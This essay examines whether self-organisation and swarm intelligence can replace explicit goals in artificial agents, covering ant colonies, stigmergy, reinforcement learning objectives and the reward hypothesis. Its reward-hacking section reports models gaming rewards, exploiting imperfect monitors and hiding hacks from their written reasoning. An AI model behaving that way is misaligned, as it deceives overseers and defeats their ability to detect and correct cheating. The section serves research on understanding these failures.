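# Can self-organisation and swarm intelligence replace explicit goals in artificial agents?

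## What would it mean for an artificial agent to have no goal?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and adjusts its actions according to the results. Examples include robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate software tools. Developers normally define success for such a system with a score, an error measure or an instruction, then shape its behaviour to meet that definition. A smaller group of researchers, drawing on cybernetics, insect biology and artificial life, instead let many simple parts interact under local rules and look for useful behaviour in the result. Some of them hold that this could make an explicit goal unnecessary.

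The usual example is an ant colony. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reports an experiment in which a colony had a short path and a long path to the same food. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) says the colony usually settles on the short path, and no ant has to compare the two. Ants mark their route with scent and prefer marked routes, and the ants on the short path get home first. Other species do this somewhat differently. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that in *Lasius niger*, ants turning back part-way contributed much more to the choice than trail-laying in both directions did.

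It is hard to identify anything in the colony that was trying to find the shorter path, though an observer would naturally describe the colony that way. Individual ants may be more capable than they look. Garnier, Combe and colleagues (2013) tested one version of this idea in *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*. They used robots because researchers know exactly what a robot's program contains. Groups of ten small robots wandered at random, turned away from obstacles and turned towards the brighter side of light trails, which a projector drew behind them in place of scent. Seven routes, from 86 to 178 centimetres long, joined a starting area to a target area. Nothing in the program referred to the length of a route or the angle of a junction, and nothing steered a robot towards the target. Over 15 one-hour runs with each of two layouts, the groups were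 more likely to settle on one of the shorter routes when the junctions were asymmetrical, as they are for an ant walking home through a natural trail network. Real ants had shown the same pattern.

A group can behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Whether that makes the group "goal-free" depends on what "goal" means.

### Agents, policies and rewards

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a current textbook definition of agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects, and use that feedback to adapt their policy. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. In the simplest case, it is a function that takes a state of the world and returns an action, as when a chess program takes a position and returns a move. A reward is a number attached to a step of the agent's experience, and the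 reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Training is the process of changing the policy based on experience. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that works with rewards, the aim of training is to make the total reward large.

The textbook definition of an agent does not include a goal. But an agent that adapts has to adapt in some direction, and feedback alone does not determine which direction is better. A robot that bumps into a wall learns that the wall is there, but not whether it should bump into more walls or fewer. Something else has to settle that, and most of the disagreement over goal-free agents is about what it is and whether a person has to write it.

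### Four places where a goal can sit

People use the word "goal" for at least four different things.

The designer's purpose is what the people who build a system want from it, whether or not they write it into the system. The selection criterion is whatever determines which behaviours or designs survive training or evolution. An internal goal is an outcome that the agent represents internally and uses to choose its actions. An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because the attribution predicts what the system will do.

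An explicit goal is a target that people write down for a system. It may be a reward function, a loss (a measure of error that training reduces), a fitness function (a score that ranks candidates in artificial evolution) or a plain instruction. Designers usually write down a target that approximates their purpose, then either use it as the selection criterion or give it to the system in the hope that the system will use it to make choices. The approximation can be poor, which is one reason people look for alternatives.

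A selection criterion can exist without anyone having set it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), made this point in its most general form when he wrote that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, reproduces the passage. In this thin sense, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has selected one resting place out of many, even if nobody wanted it there.

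Internal goals are harder to define. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, identify two properties but do not offer them as a strict definition. Goals steer behaviour towards actions that make the goal's outcome more likely, and they combine with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents injuries. Habits do not adjust to new knowledge in this way. If the water in a rat's enclosure is moved, a rat with the goal of reaching water stops going to the old spot, while a rat acting from habit keeps going there.

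An observer can ascribe a goal to an insect that the insect does not hold internally. The solitary wasp *Paralastor* digs a nest hole and builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance in five stages. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes a 1978 experiment in which a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. An observer who credited the wasp with the goal of a finished nest would have expected it to patch the hole. Its behaviour fits a chain of triggers in which each completed stage sets off the next and a round hole sets off the whole sequence from the start.

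### A thermostat, a chess program and an ant colony

The table applies the four senses to three systems. The entries for the thermostat and the chess program follow from the definitions above, not from experiments.

| | Thermostat | Chess program that learns from reward | Ant colony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's purpose | A comfortable room | Strong play | None |
| Selection criterion | None in the device, which does not learn | Reward for winning | Survival and reproduction |
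| Internal goal | A stored temperature, on a loose reading | Depends on what training produced | None for the shorter path |
| Ascribed goal | "It wants 20 degrees" | "It wants to win" | "It is looking for the shortest route" |

The thermostat's set temperature is an explicit goal, and the device contains something that stands for it and controls the heating. If that is enough for an internal goal, a thermostat has one. On Abel and Ho's account it is not enough, because the stored temperature doesn't combine with anything, so if someone opens a window, the heating keeps running. The stricter reading is more useful here because on the loose one almost any control device has a goal, and the definition alone would settle whether artificial agents could do without one.

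In the chess program, a designer might write a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Abel and Ho note that in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning the reward function represents the agent's goal. This convention describes the task and does not settle what the finished program contains. After training, engineers can delete the reward function and the program will play as before, using its learned policy. That policy might be an enormous store of responses, with a move for each kind of position and nothing that represents checkmate. Or the program might look several moves ahead, represent the positions that could arise, and pick moves that lead to won ones. Both could earn the same reward, so a system trained on an explicit goal can still lack an internal one. An agent can also have internal goals without an explicit one. People have many, even though nobody wrote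 down a target for them.

The ant colony has no designer, but it does have a selection criterion, since natural selection favoured ants whose ways of foraging left more offspring. As for internal goals, Garnier and colleagues report in their 2007 review that individual insects need no map or representation of the structures they produce. Each ant has about 20 elementary behaviours on average and responds to local cues with certain probabilities. At the level of the colony, the scent trail guides the ants' choices, but it is a record of where ants have walked and does not represent an outcome still to be reached.

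It is not clear which goal an observer should ascribe to the colony. A trail network could serve to shorten travel, keep the ants together, withstand breaks or search the ground well. When the two branches of a bridge to the food are equally long, the colony still crowds onto one of them, and it ends up on each branch in about half of the experiments. An observer who assumed that the colony was looking for the shortest route could not have predicted this crowding. The description "it gathers on one route" fits the results for both equal and unequal branches, but it sounds much less like a purpose.

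"The colony has no goal" is true if it means that nobody designed the colony for a purpose, or that no ant represents the shorter path, but false if it means that nothing ever selected for good foraging. Claims that a machine has no goal are ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity is more misleading there because machines do have designers.

### Self-organisation, emergence, swarm intelligence and stigmergy

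Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions among the parts of a system, with no part directing the whole. Garnier and colleagues add that the order must not be explicitly coded in the individual parts. This definition specifies where order comes from and does not refer to goals. Molecules, which have no goals, can self-organise into a crystal, and pedestrians can self-organise into lanes on a pavement even though each has a destination. Whether a system counts as self-organising depends partly on the level at which someone describes it.

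Ashby was writing about self-organising systems by 1947, but according to Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to Ashby (1962), *Principles of the self-organizing system*, he wanted to refute the idea that a machine could change its own organisation by itself. Ashby's model was the homeostat, a machine with a few essential variables that had to stay within a working range. If a change in the environment pushed them out of range, a higher level of the machine reset the connections of the lower level at random, and the homeostat survived only if the new setting worked. In Ashby's analysis, the lower level only appears to reorganise itself, because the novelty comes entirely from the random resetting above it. The machine also has a standard, the range within which the variables must stay, and somebody would have to choose that range for an engineered homeostat.

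Emergence is the appearance in a whole of a property or pattern that no part has on its own. Entomologists adopted the idea before there was any mechanism to support it. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony is an organism and, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau report, ended up calling the colony an "at present inexplicable emergent level". The French biologist Etienne Rabaud took the opposite view, that each insect works as if it were alone and any cooperation is accidental. Neither view explained why the insects' collective work fits together.

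The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a nest. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. One termite's building changes the shape of the nest, and the new shape prompts the next action, by the same termite or another. Each termite seems to be working alone because the insects interact through the nest. Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues (2026) trace the spread of the concept from insects to AI, the internet and Wikipedia in *Stigmergy*. They also tested stigmergy on people by having about 40 anonymous participants write a story and a discussion paper together. The results were creative and varied but not very coherent. The participants knew that they were writing a story, so stigmergy does not require agents that lack goals.

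Swarm intelligence is problem-solving by a group whose members follow simple local rules and have no leader. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term in 1989, in work on robotic systems made of many simple units. The term also names a field, which *Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) defines as the study of natural and artificial systems of many individuals that coordinate through decentralised control and self-organisation.

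### The weak claim and the strong claim

Two different proposals draw on these ideas. The weaker one is that self-organisation can make a system more robust, easier to scale or less dependent on central control, while people still specify the system's goals.

Van Aardt and Marwala (2007), in *A Study in a Hybrid Centralised-Swarm Agent Community*, give a clear instance. Four captor agents chase a fugitive around a grid, and each captor has its own neural network, which proposes that captor's next move. If the combined proposals break the rules, a central agent with a view of the whole board takes over. It searches for moves that make a single number small:

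S = Σ √((X_N − X_A)² + (Y_N − Y_A)²)

Here (X_N, Y_N) is the position of captor N, (X_A, Y_A) is the position of the fugitive, and S is the total distance from all the captors to the fugitive. The captors then train on the central agent's moves, so that they need it less over time. Van Aardt and Marwala chose this arrangement because they expected that in a pure swarm, where each captor minimises its own distance, the captors would end up blocking one another. The captors learned many moves but often proposed several directions at once, and the paper includes no capture rates by which to judge the result. But the formula for S is still an explicit goal, and the swarm changes only which agents carry it out.

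The strong claim is that self-organisation could give people capable, adaptive agents without anyone specifying a goal. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) presents an unusually sweeping version of this claim. It proposes RECLAIM, a framework that has not yet been built, in which small neural networks compete for computational energy in a simulated environment. Processing data uses energy. Units that compress and predict their data well gain a surplus, and units that run out dissolve. The framework has no reward function, loss function or human evaluator, and Zare writes that the units "do not try to do anything".

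Zare concedes that the energy equation is "a designed selection criterion", but replies that it measures whether a unit can survive in the simulated physics, not whether it obeys a human goal. This is partly right, since a rule that removes whatever runs out of energy is less specific than a score for chess or for pleasing a user. Still, a researcher chooses the data, the energy supply and how much energy processing uses, and ties survival to good prediction in the hope that intelligence will follow. The system therefore still has a designer's purpose and a selection criterion that may or may not serve it. Zare also predicts that the units will develop intrinsic motivation, which would reintroduce something like internal goals. RECLAIM has no written task, but it is goal-free in few other ways.

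Zare's main argument that the approach could work is that biological evolution produced the human brain without an objective function or a designer. This is good evidence that intelligence can arise without an explicit goal, but much weaker evidence that people could get the agents they want this way, because evolution took roughly 3.8 billion years and the result did not have to meet anyone's requirements.

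The weak claim is easy to accept because it leaves the goal in place. The strong claim needs testing, and the lack of a reward function is not enough to establish it. An energy budget, a survival rule or a measure of novelty can play the same role as a reward function, and someone may have chosen it with a result in mind.

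## What do goals do in today's reinforcement learning agents?

The standard objective in reinforcement learning gives each policy a score:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ r_t ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

π stands for the policy, and J(π) is the score that training is meant to raise. The letter t counts the steps of the agent's experience, r_t is the reward at step t, and Σ adds the rewards together. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and the formula raises it to the power t, so later rewards count for less. E_π means the expected value, which is the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows π. The formula needs an average because both the policy and the world can involve chance.

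Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a door and 0 at every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching the door at step 5 is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and reaching it at step 10 is worth about 0.35. Training will therefore favour fast routes, although the reward function has no term for speed. That preference comes from γ, which the designer also chose.

*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's core dogmas. Under this hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising a total like this one.

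### One learning step

The smallest useful example has an agent with two buttons, A and B. Pressing A gives a reward of 1, pressing B gives 0, and the episode ends after one press, so the discount plays no part. The policy stores a preference for each button, h_A and h_B, both starting at 0. A formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities:

p_A = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B))

With equal preferences, the agent presses each button with probability 0.5. Its expected reward is 1 × p_A + 0 × p_B, which equals p_A.

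A policy-gradient algorithm changes each preference in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. That effect is p_A(1 − p_A) = 0.25 for h_A and −p_A p_B = −0.25 for h_B. With a step size of 1, the preferences move to +0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of pressing A rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

A real algorithm has no access to the expected reward, so it estimates the change from trials. After each press, it multiplies the reward by 1 − p for the pressed button and by −p for the other, where p is the probability of the button being updated, and adds each result to that button's preference. If the agent presses A, the preferences change by +0.5 and −0.5. If it presses B, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Each happens half the time, so the average change is again +0.25 and −0.25.

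If both buttons gave a reward of 1, the average change in this calculation would be zero, because learning has a direction only when the rewards differ. The reward appears in the calculation only as a multiplier. After the update, the agent contains two slightly changed preferences, neither of which represents reward.

### The jobs that reward does

The reward lets training assign credit to earlier actions. A chess program may win on move 40 because of something it did on move 12, so a simple policy-gradient algorithm makes every move it chose before the win more likely, including the bad ones. Bad moves become less likely only over many games, because they appear more often in losses.

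Reward also ranks policies. The policy that presses A with probability 0.62 has a higher J than the one that presses it with probability 0.5, and without J neither would count as better.

It also determines when the policy stops changing. A second expected update in the button example would raise the probability of A to about 0.73. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the next update changes each preference by only about 0.01. If somebody then swapped the rewards, the policy would move back, very slowly at first.

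Finally, people use the total reward to judge whether training has worked. A score can be used this way even if it plays no part in training. For example, a developer could build a system by self-organisation and then score the finished system on a task. The developer would still have an explicit goal, even though the learning process wouldn't, and would probably discard systems that scored badly. The score would then be a selection criterion again, applied to whole systems instead of single actions.

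If the designer deletes the reward from the button example without replacing it, the preferences stay at 0 and the agent keeps pressing buttons at random.

### Layers of goals in a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model has several explicit goals, because developers train the model in stages and a user then tells it what to do.

The first stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to about 0.69. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google's model card for a 2025 model, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pre-training material.

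The second stage, post-training, uses different targets. The same document lists instructions paired with responses, along with data on human preferences and tool use. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. Where a computer can check an answer, for instance by running tests on code, developers can use the check as the reward. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes reinforcement learning on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

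The last explicit goal is the instruction a user types at run time, such as "find out why this program crashes and fix it". The instruction is text in the model's input and doesn't normally change the model's parameters. It works because earlier training made the model responsive to instructions. The prediction loss and the rewards are selection criteria, since they determine which parameters training keeps. The instruction is closer to an internal goal, because the model has to represent it somehow to follow it.

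It is useful to ask what would remain if developers left each of these out:

- Without pre-training, reinforcement learning would start from a network that produces random tokens. Such a network would almost never pass a test on a piece of code, so nearly every reward would be 0, and the button example shows how much an agent learns from that.
- Without post-training, developers would have a model that continues text. Given a question, it might continue with an answer, or with nine more questions in the style of an exam paper.
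- Without an instruction, the agent would have no assigned task but would keep every tendency that training gave it. It might ask the user for a task, which is itself a trained behaviour.

A language-model agent with no instructions is not goal-free in any strong sense, because its designers have already shaped it to meet their targets.

### When the reward goes and the goal stays

Some methods need no hand-written reward, which helps to distinguish the reward from the goal. One family trains goal-conditioned policies, which take the current state and a desired state and return an action. Developers usually still have to write a rule for measuring how close the agent came to the desired state. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) presents goal-conditioned supervised learning with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), which learns to measure closeness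 from the agent's own experience. The paper's motivating example is a robot on a distant planet, whose designers can't foresee every goal worth pursuing there.

GCSL-NF builds on an older method, GCSL, which relabels failures. If a robot sets out from A for B but ends up at C, its path still demonstrates how to reach C. GCSL stores the path as a success for the goal C and trains the policy to imitate it. The weakness is that every attempt counts as a success at some goal. A robot that tends to turn right will collect many demonstrations of how to reach places on the right, and training on them strengthens that tendency.

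GCSL-NF uses the same path a second time to compare the result, C, with the original goal, B. It estimates how close they are with a similarity function trained on pairs of states. Two states visited within a few steps of each other on one path are examples of "near", and states many steps apart or on different paths are examples of "far". Suppose the policy gave the robot's actions a 0.8 chance of reaching B, and the similarity function puts the closeness of C to B at 0.1. Training then lowers the 0.8 towards 0.1, with the most weight on the last actions of the path.

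Zhang and colleagues compared GCSL-NF with five other methods in five simulated environments. Two of the other methods needed a written reward, which the researchers calculated from the straight-line distance between the agent's final state and the goal. In an open space every method did well. The advantage of GCSL-NF was clearest when the agent had only laser range-finder readings instead of its coordinates, because the straight-line distance between two sets of readings is a poor measure of how far apart two places are. In another task a robot arm had to reach a puck, push it to a target and then move to a target of its own, and GCSL-NF was the only method that learned this reliably. In a continuous version of the pushing task, a rival method that also needs no written reward did about as well.

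The most informative experiments about goals are those in which the researchers removed the original goal. In a navigation task with an obstacle, a version that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck. A version that learned only from comparisons with the original goal kept improving, but slowly, and combining the two worked best. In a different test, the researchers first trained the policy for ten steps towards always moving right. GCSL never recovered from this bias, while GCSL-NF almost reached the performance it had without it. GCSL-NF also returned to its earlier level after the researchers moved all the goals to the diagonally opposite room after 20,000 episodes.

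These simulations are small, but they show that without the original goal, the agent learns to repeat what it already does. GCSL-NF removes the reward function but keeps the other explicit goals. The researchers chose the distribution from which the algorithm draws its targets and wrote the losses, and the agent receives a desired state at the start of every episode. The method also needs goals that correspond to something the agent can observe, so it could not directly use an instruction like "look for signs of life" until somebody translated it into states, waypoints or checkable rules.

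### Reward hacking

The main complaint against explicit goals is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the written measure without doing what its designers wanted. Zhou and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. If the reward depends on how much mess is visible, hiding it earns as much as cleaning it and may be quicker. The learning update multiplies by the reward, which is the same in both cases, so it strengthens hiding as much as it would have strengthened cleaning.

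*Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that people use the term for both misspecified-reward exploitation, in which reinforcement learning strengthens an unwanted behaviour because it scores highly, and task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in its input. For example, a coding model might copy the expected outputs of some tests into its program instead of solving the problem. This is misspecified-reward exploitation if the tests supplied the reward during training, and task gaming if a user asked the finished model to make the tests pass. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. They also need different remedies, because repairing the reward function won't help with a model that games a user's badly worded request.

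An obvious remedy is to penalise hacking. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates for an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For illustration, suppose success adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 2. The agent succeeds 50% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. If the monitor catches a violation with probability q, breaking the rules has an expected reward of 0.9 − 2q, which is higher than the 0.5 expected from following them whenever q is below 0.2.

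Developers can raise the penalty or improve the monitor, but the same training favours any change in the agent that lowers q. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe. This argument is about which behaviours the reward favours, and whether a particular training run finds them depends on what the agent tries.

Something similar seems to have happened in a training run that Google has described. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In this run, the training pressure also reached that reasoning and penalised shortcuts that the model discussed openly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions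 that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the total number of hacks, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable Google run where the written reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often. The percentages come from a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so they are not rates for Gemini 4 Argon, the report's main subject.

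Models can also learn to hide their hacks without a penalty of this kind. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which various open-source models consistently hacked their rewards across a range of settings. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version. The models in those runs learned to hack while their written reasoning described honest attempts at the problem.

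This is a good reason to distrust written measures, but a weaker reason to expect unwritten ones to do better. Hacking can occur whenever the selection criterion differs from the designer's purpose, even if nobody wrote the criterion down. In Zare's proposed RECLAIM framework, for example, a unit that found a stretch of very predictable data could build up an energy surplus without becoming more intelligent.

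### Does a trained agent want reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks it is usually a mistake to describe a system that hacks its reward as wanting the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't build a separate model of how the world works. The button example uses a method of this kind.

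Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can. A person presses a button each time it succeeds, and each press strengthens whatever produced the success, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, since training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. It may even have a reason not to, because if it already acts to get trash put away, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and puts away less trash.

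The update in the button example is consistent with this picture, because the reward changes the agent's preferences but isn't represented in them. But that agent has only two numbers and could hardly want anything, so the example doesn't show what happens in a large network.

Turner answers two arguments that trained agents will seek reward. The first is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. The proofs assume very thorough exploration, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking the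 goal, red things or reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour reward-seeking. Lukas Finnveden added that the two aims constantly favour different actions when people provide the ratings, because an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. On this view, Turner's red object is a special case, because the reward and its accompaniments always occur together.

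Steve Byrnes defended a milder version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. An agent that comes to care about the task early on might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Other features of training can also favour a policy that scores slightly lower. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would plausibly lead an agent to value the task over the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Richard Ngo had changed his view in a similar way to Turner, but thought Turner stated the point far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake.

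Much of the disagreement is about how often reward diverges from success at the task during training, and whether the agent has any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Language models are more likely to meet the second condition because they are trained on text about rewards, ratings and tests before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner's robot starts with concepts related to trash. Turner's essay mentions the case of a pre-trained language model, but Turner had not yet tried to analyse it.

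Reward hacking doesn't show which account is right. A model that copies the expected outputs into its program might be trying to get reward, pass tests or satisfy the user, and its behaviour would look the same in each case. Google's training run is also compatible with both accounts. The model may have learned to hide its hacks from whatever assigned the rewards, or reasoning that mentioned hacks may have received less reward and become rarer without any intent to hide them.

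Even if Turner is right, agents trained on reward can still have goals. The trash robot's goal is to get the trash put away. Turner argues that the reward function isn't a reliable guide to what the goal will be. The same would apply to an agent that developed under some other selection criterion.

Most debate about these questions has been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research tested it across several training pipelines and models. If the method can be made to work for a trait as hard to identify as reward-seeking, it could help show whether training favours reward-seeking itself or only strengthens behaviour that happens to earn reward.

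## Can every purpose be written as a reward?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If this reward hypothesis is true, a reward function can express any purpose a designer might have for an agent. Otherwise, some purposes require something other than a reward function, which could be a reason to look at systems with no written objective.

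### Two claims about reward

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, argues that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This thesis is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, but it is about where abilities such as perception and language come from, whereas the reward hypothesis is about what a reward function can express. Either could be true without the other. Every purpose might have a matching reward function, even if an agent that learned only from reward would take far too long to learn to talk. Or maximising reward might be enough to produce intelligence, even if some of the purposes people care about can't be expressed as a reward.

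In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Stephen Hanson, who has a background in animal behaviour, asked why the 2021 paper didn't explain how agents build internal models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was about the problem, not the methods for solving it. On this reading, reward is enough to specify what the agent has to achieve, and an agent that needs a model to get reward will be driven to build one.

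Precup has since argued that reward is not quite enough. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) discuss actions that organise an agent's surroundings, such as tidying a desk before work or writing an address in a notebook. These actions earn no reward at the time, and standard algorithms have trouble discovering that they help later. The paper proposes a second drive, called coherence, towards a good fit between the agent and its environment. This is an objection to "reward is enough" but not to the reward hypothesis, because a designer who wants the agent to reach the address can still reward it for getting there, even if the agent needs another drive to learn to use a notebook.

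### Goals as rankings of histories

Sutton's reward hypothesis is worded too loosely to prove or refute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states it precisely and works out exactly when it holds.

Bowling and colleagues start from histories, which are the sequences of observations and actions that an agent goes through. Because policies and environments both involve chance, a policy usually leads to a lottery over histories, such as a 90% chance that a robot reaches the door and a 10% chance that it gets stuck. The paper treats a goal as a preference relation, which ranks these lotteries. It writes A ≿ B when lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B when the two are equally good. One policy is at least as good as another if the lottery it produces ranks at least as high at every step from some point onwards.

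The ranking covers only what happens, not how the environment works, so a designer can want a robot to deliver coffee before knowing which corridors are open. In one version of the result, the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent. The designer supplies the rewards and may observe more than the agent does. The ranking is then the designer's purpose, and the reward function is an explicit goal that is supposed to express it.

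### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues identify five conditions on the ranking. The first four come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the list below, pA + (1 − p)C means a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Someone may like an apple and a banana equally, but can't have no view about how they compare.
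- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, can't prefer chocolate to an apple.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
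- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Suppose a taxi designer ranks a fast trip above a slow trip and a slow trip above a crash, but won't accept any chance of a crash, however small, in exchange for speed. This ranking breaks the axiom, because no gamble between a fast trip and a crash is exactly as good as a slow trip.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Take two lotteries, A and B, and put the same extra step t in front of both to make t·A and t·B. The gap in value between t·A and t·B must be γ(t) times the gap between A and B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that belongs to the step. Bowling and colleagues express this without assuming that values are numbers:

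1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

If an apple is worth 10 to someone, a banana is worth 6, and a minute's wait has a discount factor of 0.5, then after a minute's wait for either fruit the apple is worth only 2 more than the banana, instead of 4. With a discount factor of 1, the gap stays at 4, and someone who faces a fair coin toss between two histories doesn't care which of them the wait would delay.

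A taste for variety breaks this axiom. Suppose someone prefers a banana after an apple, but an apple after a banana. Their preference then depends on which fruit they ate first, and multiplying a gap by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but not reverse it. A simple repair is to include the previous fruit in what the agent observes. Eating a banana after an apple is then a different step from eating a banana after a banana, so the two can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues report that adding information to the state in this way resolves a similar counterexample.

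### The Markov Reward Theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the first four axioms exactly when it is possible to give each history a number, its utility, and rank lotteries by their average utility. These axioms already allow a kind of reward, in which a designer gives the agent, after each step, the change in the utility of its history so far. But calculating that change could require remembering the entire history.

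The fifth axiom removes the need for that memory. It allows a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent step. According to the Markov Reward Theorem, a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each possible step t such that ranking lotteries by average utility reproduces the preferences, with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

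Here h is the rest of the history after step t, and an empty history has a utility of 0.

For example, suppose a robot reaches a door on its third step. The first two steps have a reward of 0, the third has a reward of 1, and the discount is always 0.9. Working backwards, we start with the last step, which alone has a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Adding the second step gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and adding the first gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is the discounted total that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise, except that the discount can differ from step to step. A discount of 0 makes everything afterwards irrelevant, as at the end of a game.

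A Markov reward function that captures the ranking exists if and only if all five axioms hold. When they do, Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for constructing it from the preferences. Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, concludes that anyone who writes a reward function is committed to all five axioms, whether or not they have thought about them.

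The theorem doesn't guarantee that a designer will find the right reward function. A robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it has a badly chosen reward, even though a better one may well exist. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent trained on the right reward would come to want what the designer wants. That is a separate question, and Turner and Christiano disagree about it.

Psychologists have found many ways people's choices break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the goals people express are distinct from how they behave when pursuing them. Someone can pursue a consistent goal inconsistently because they are tired or bad at probability. This is a fair reply to evidence about mistakes, but it doesn't cover purposes that would still break an axiom after careful thought.

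### Ways of living that nobody can rank

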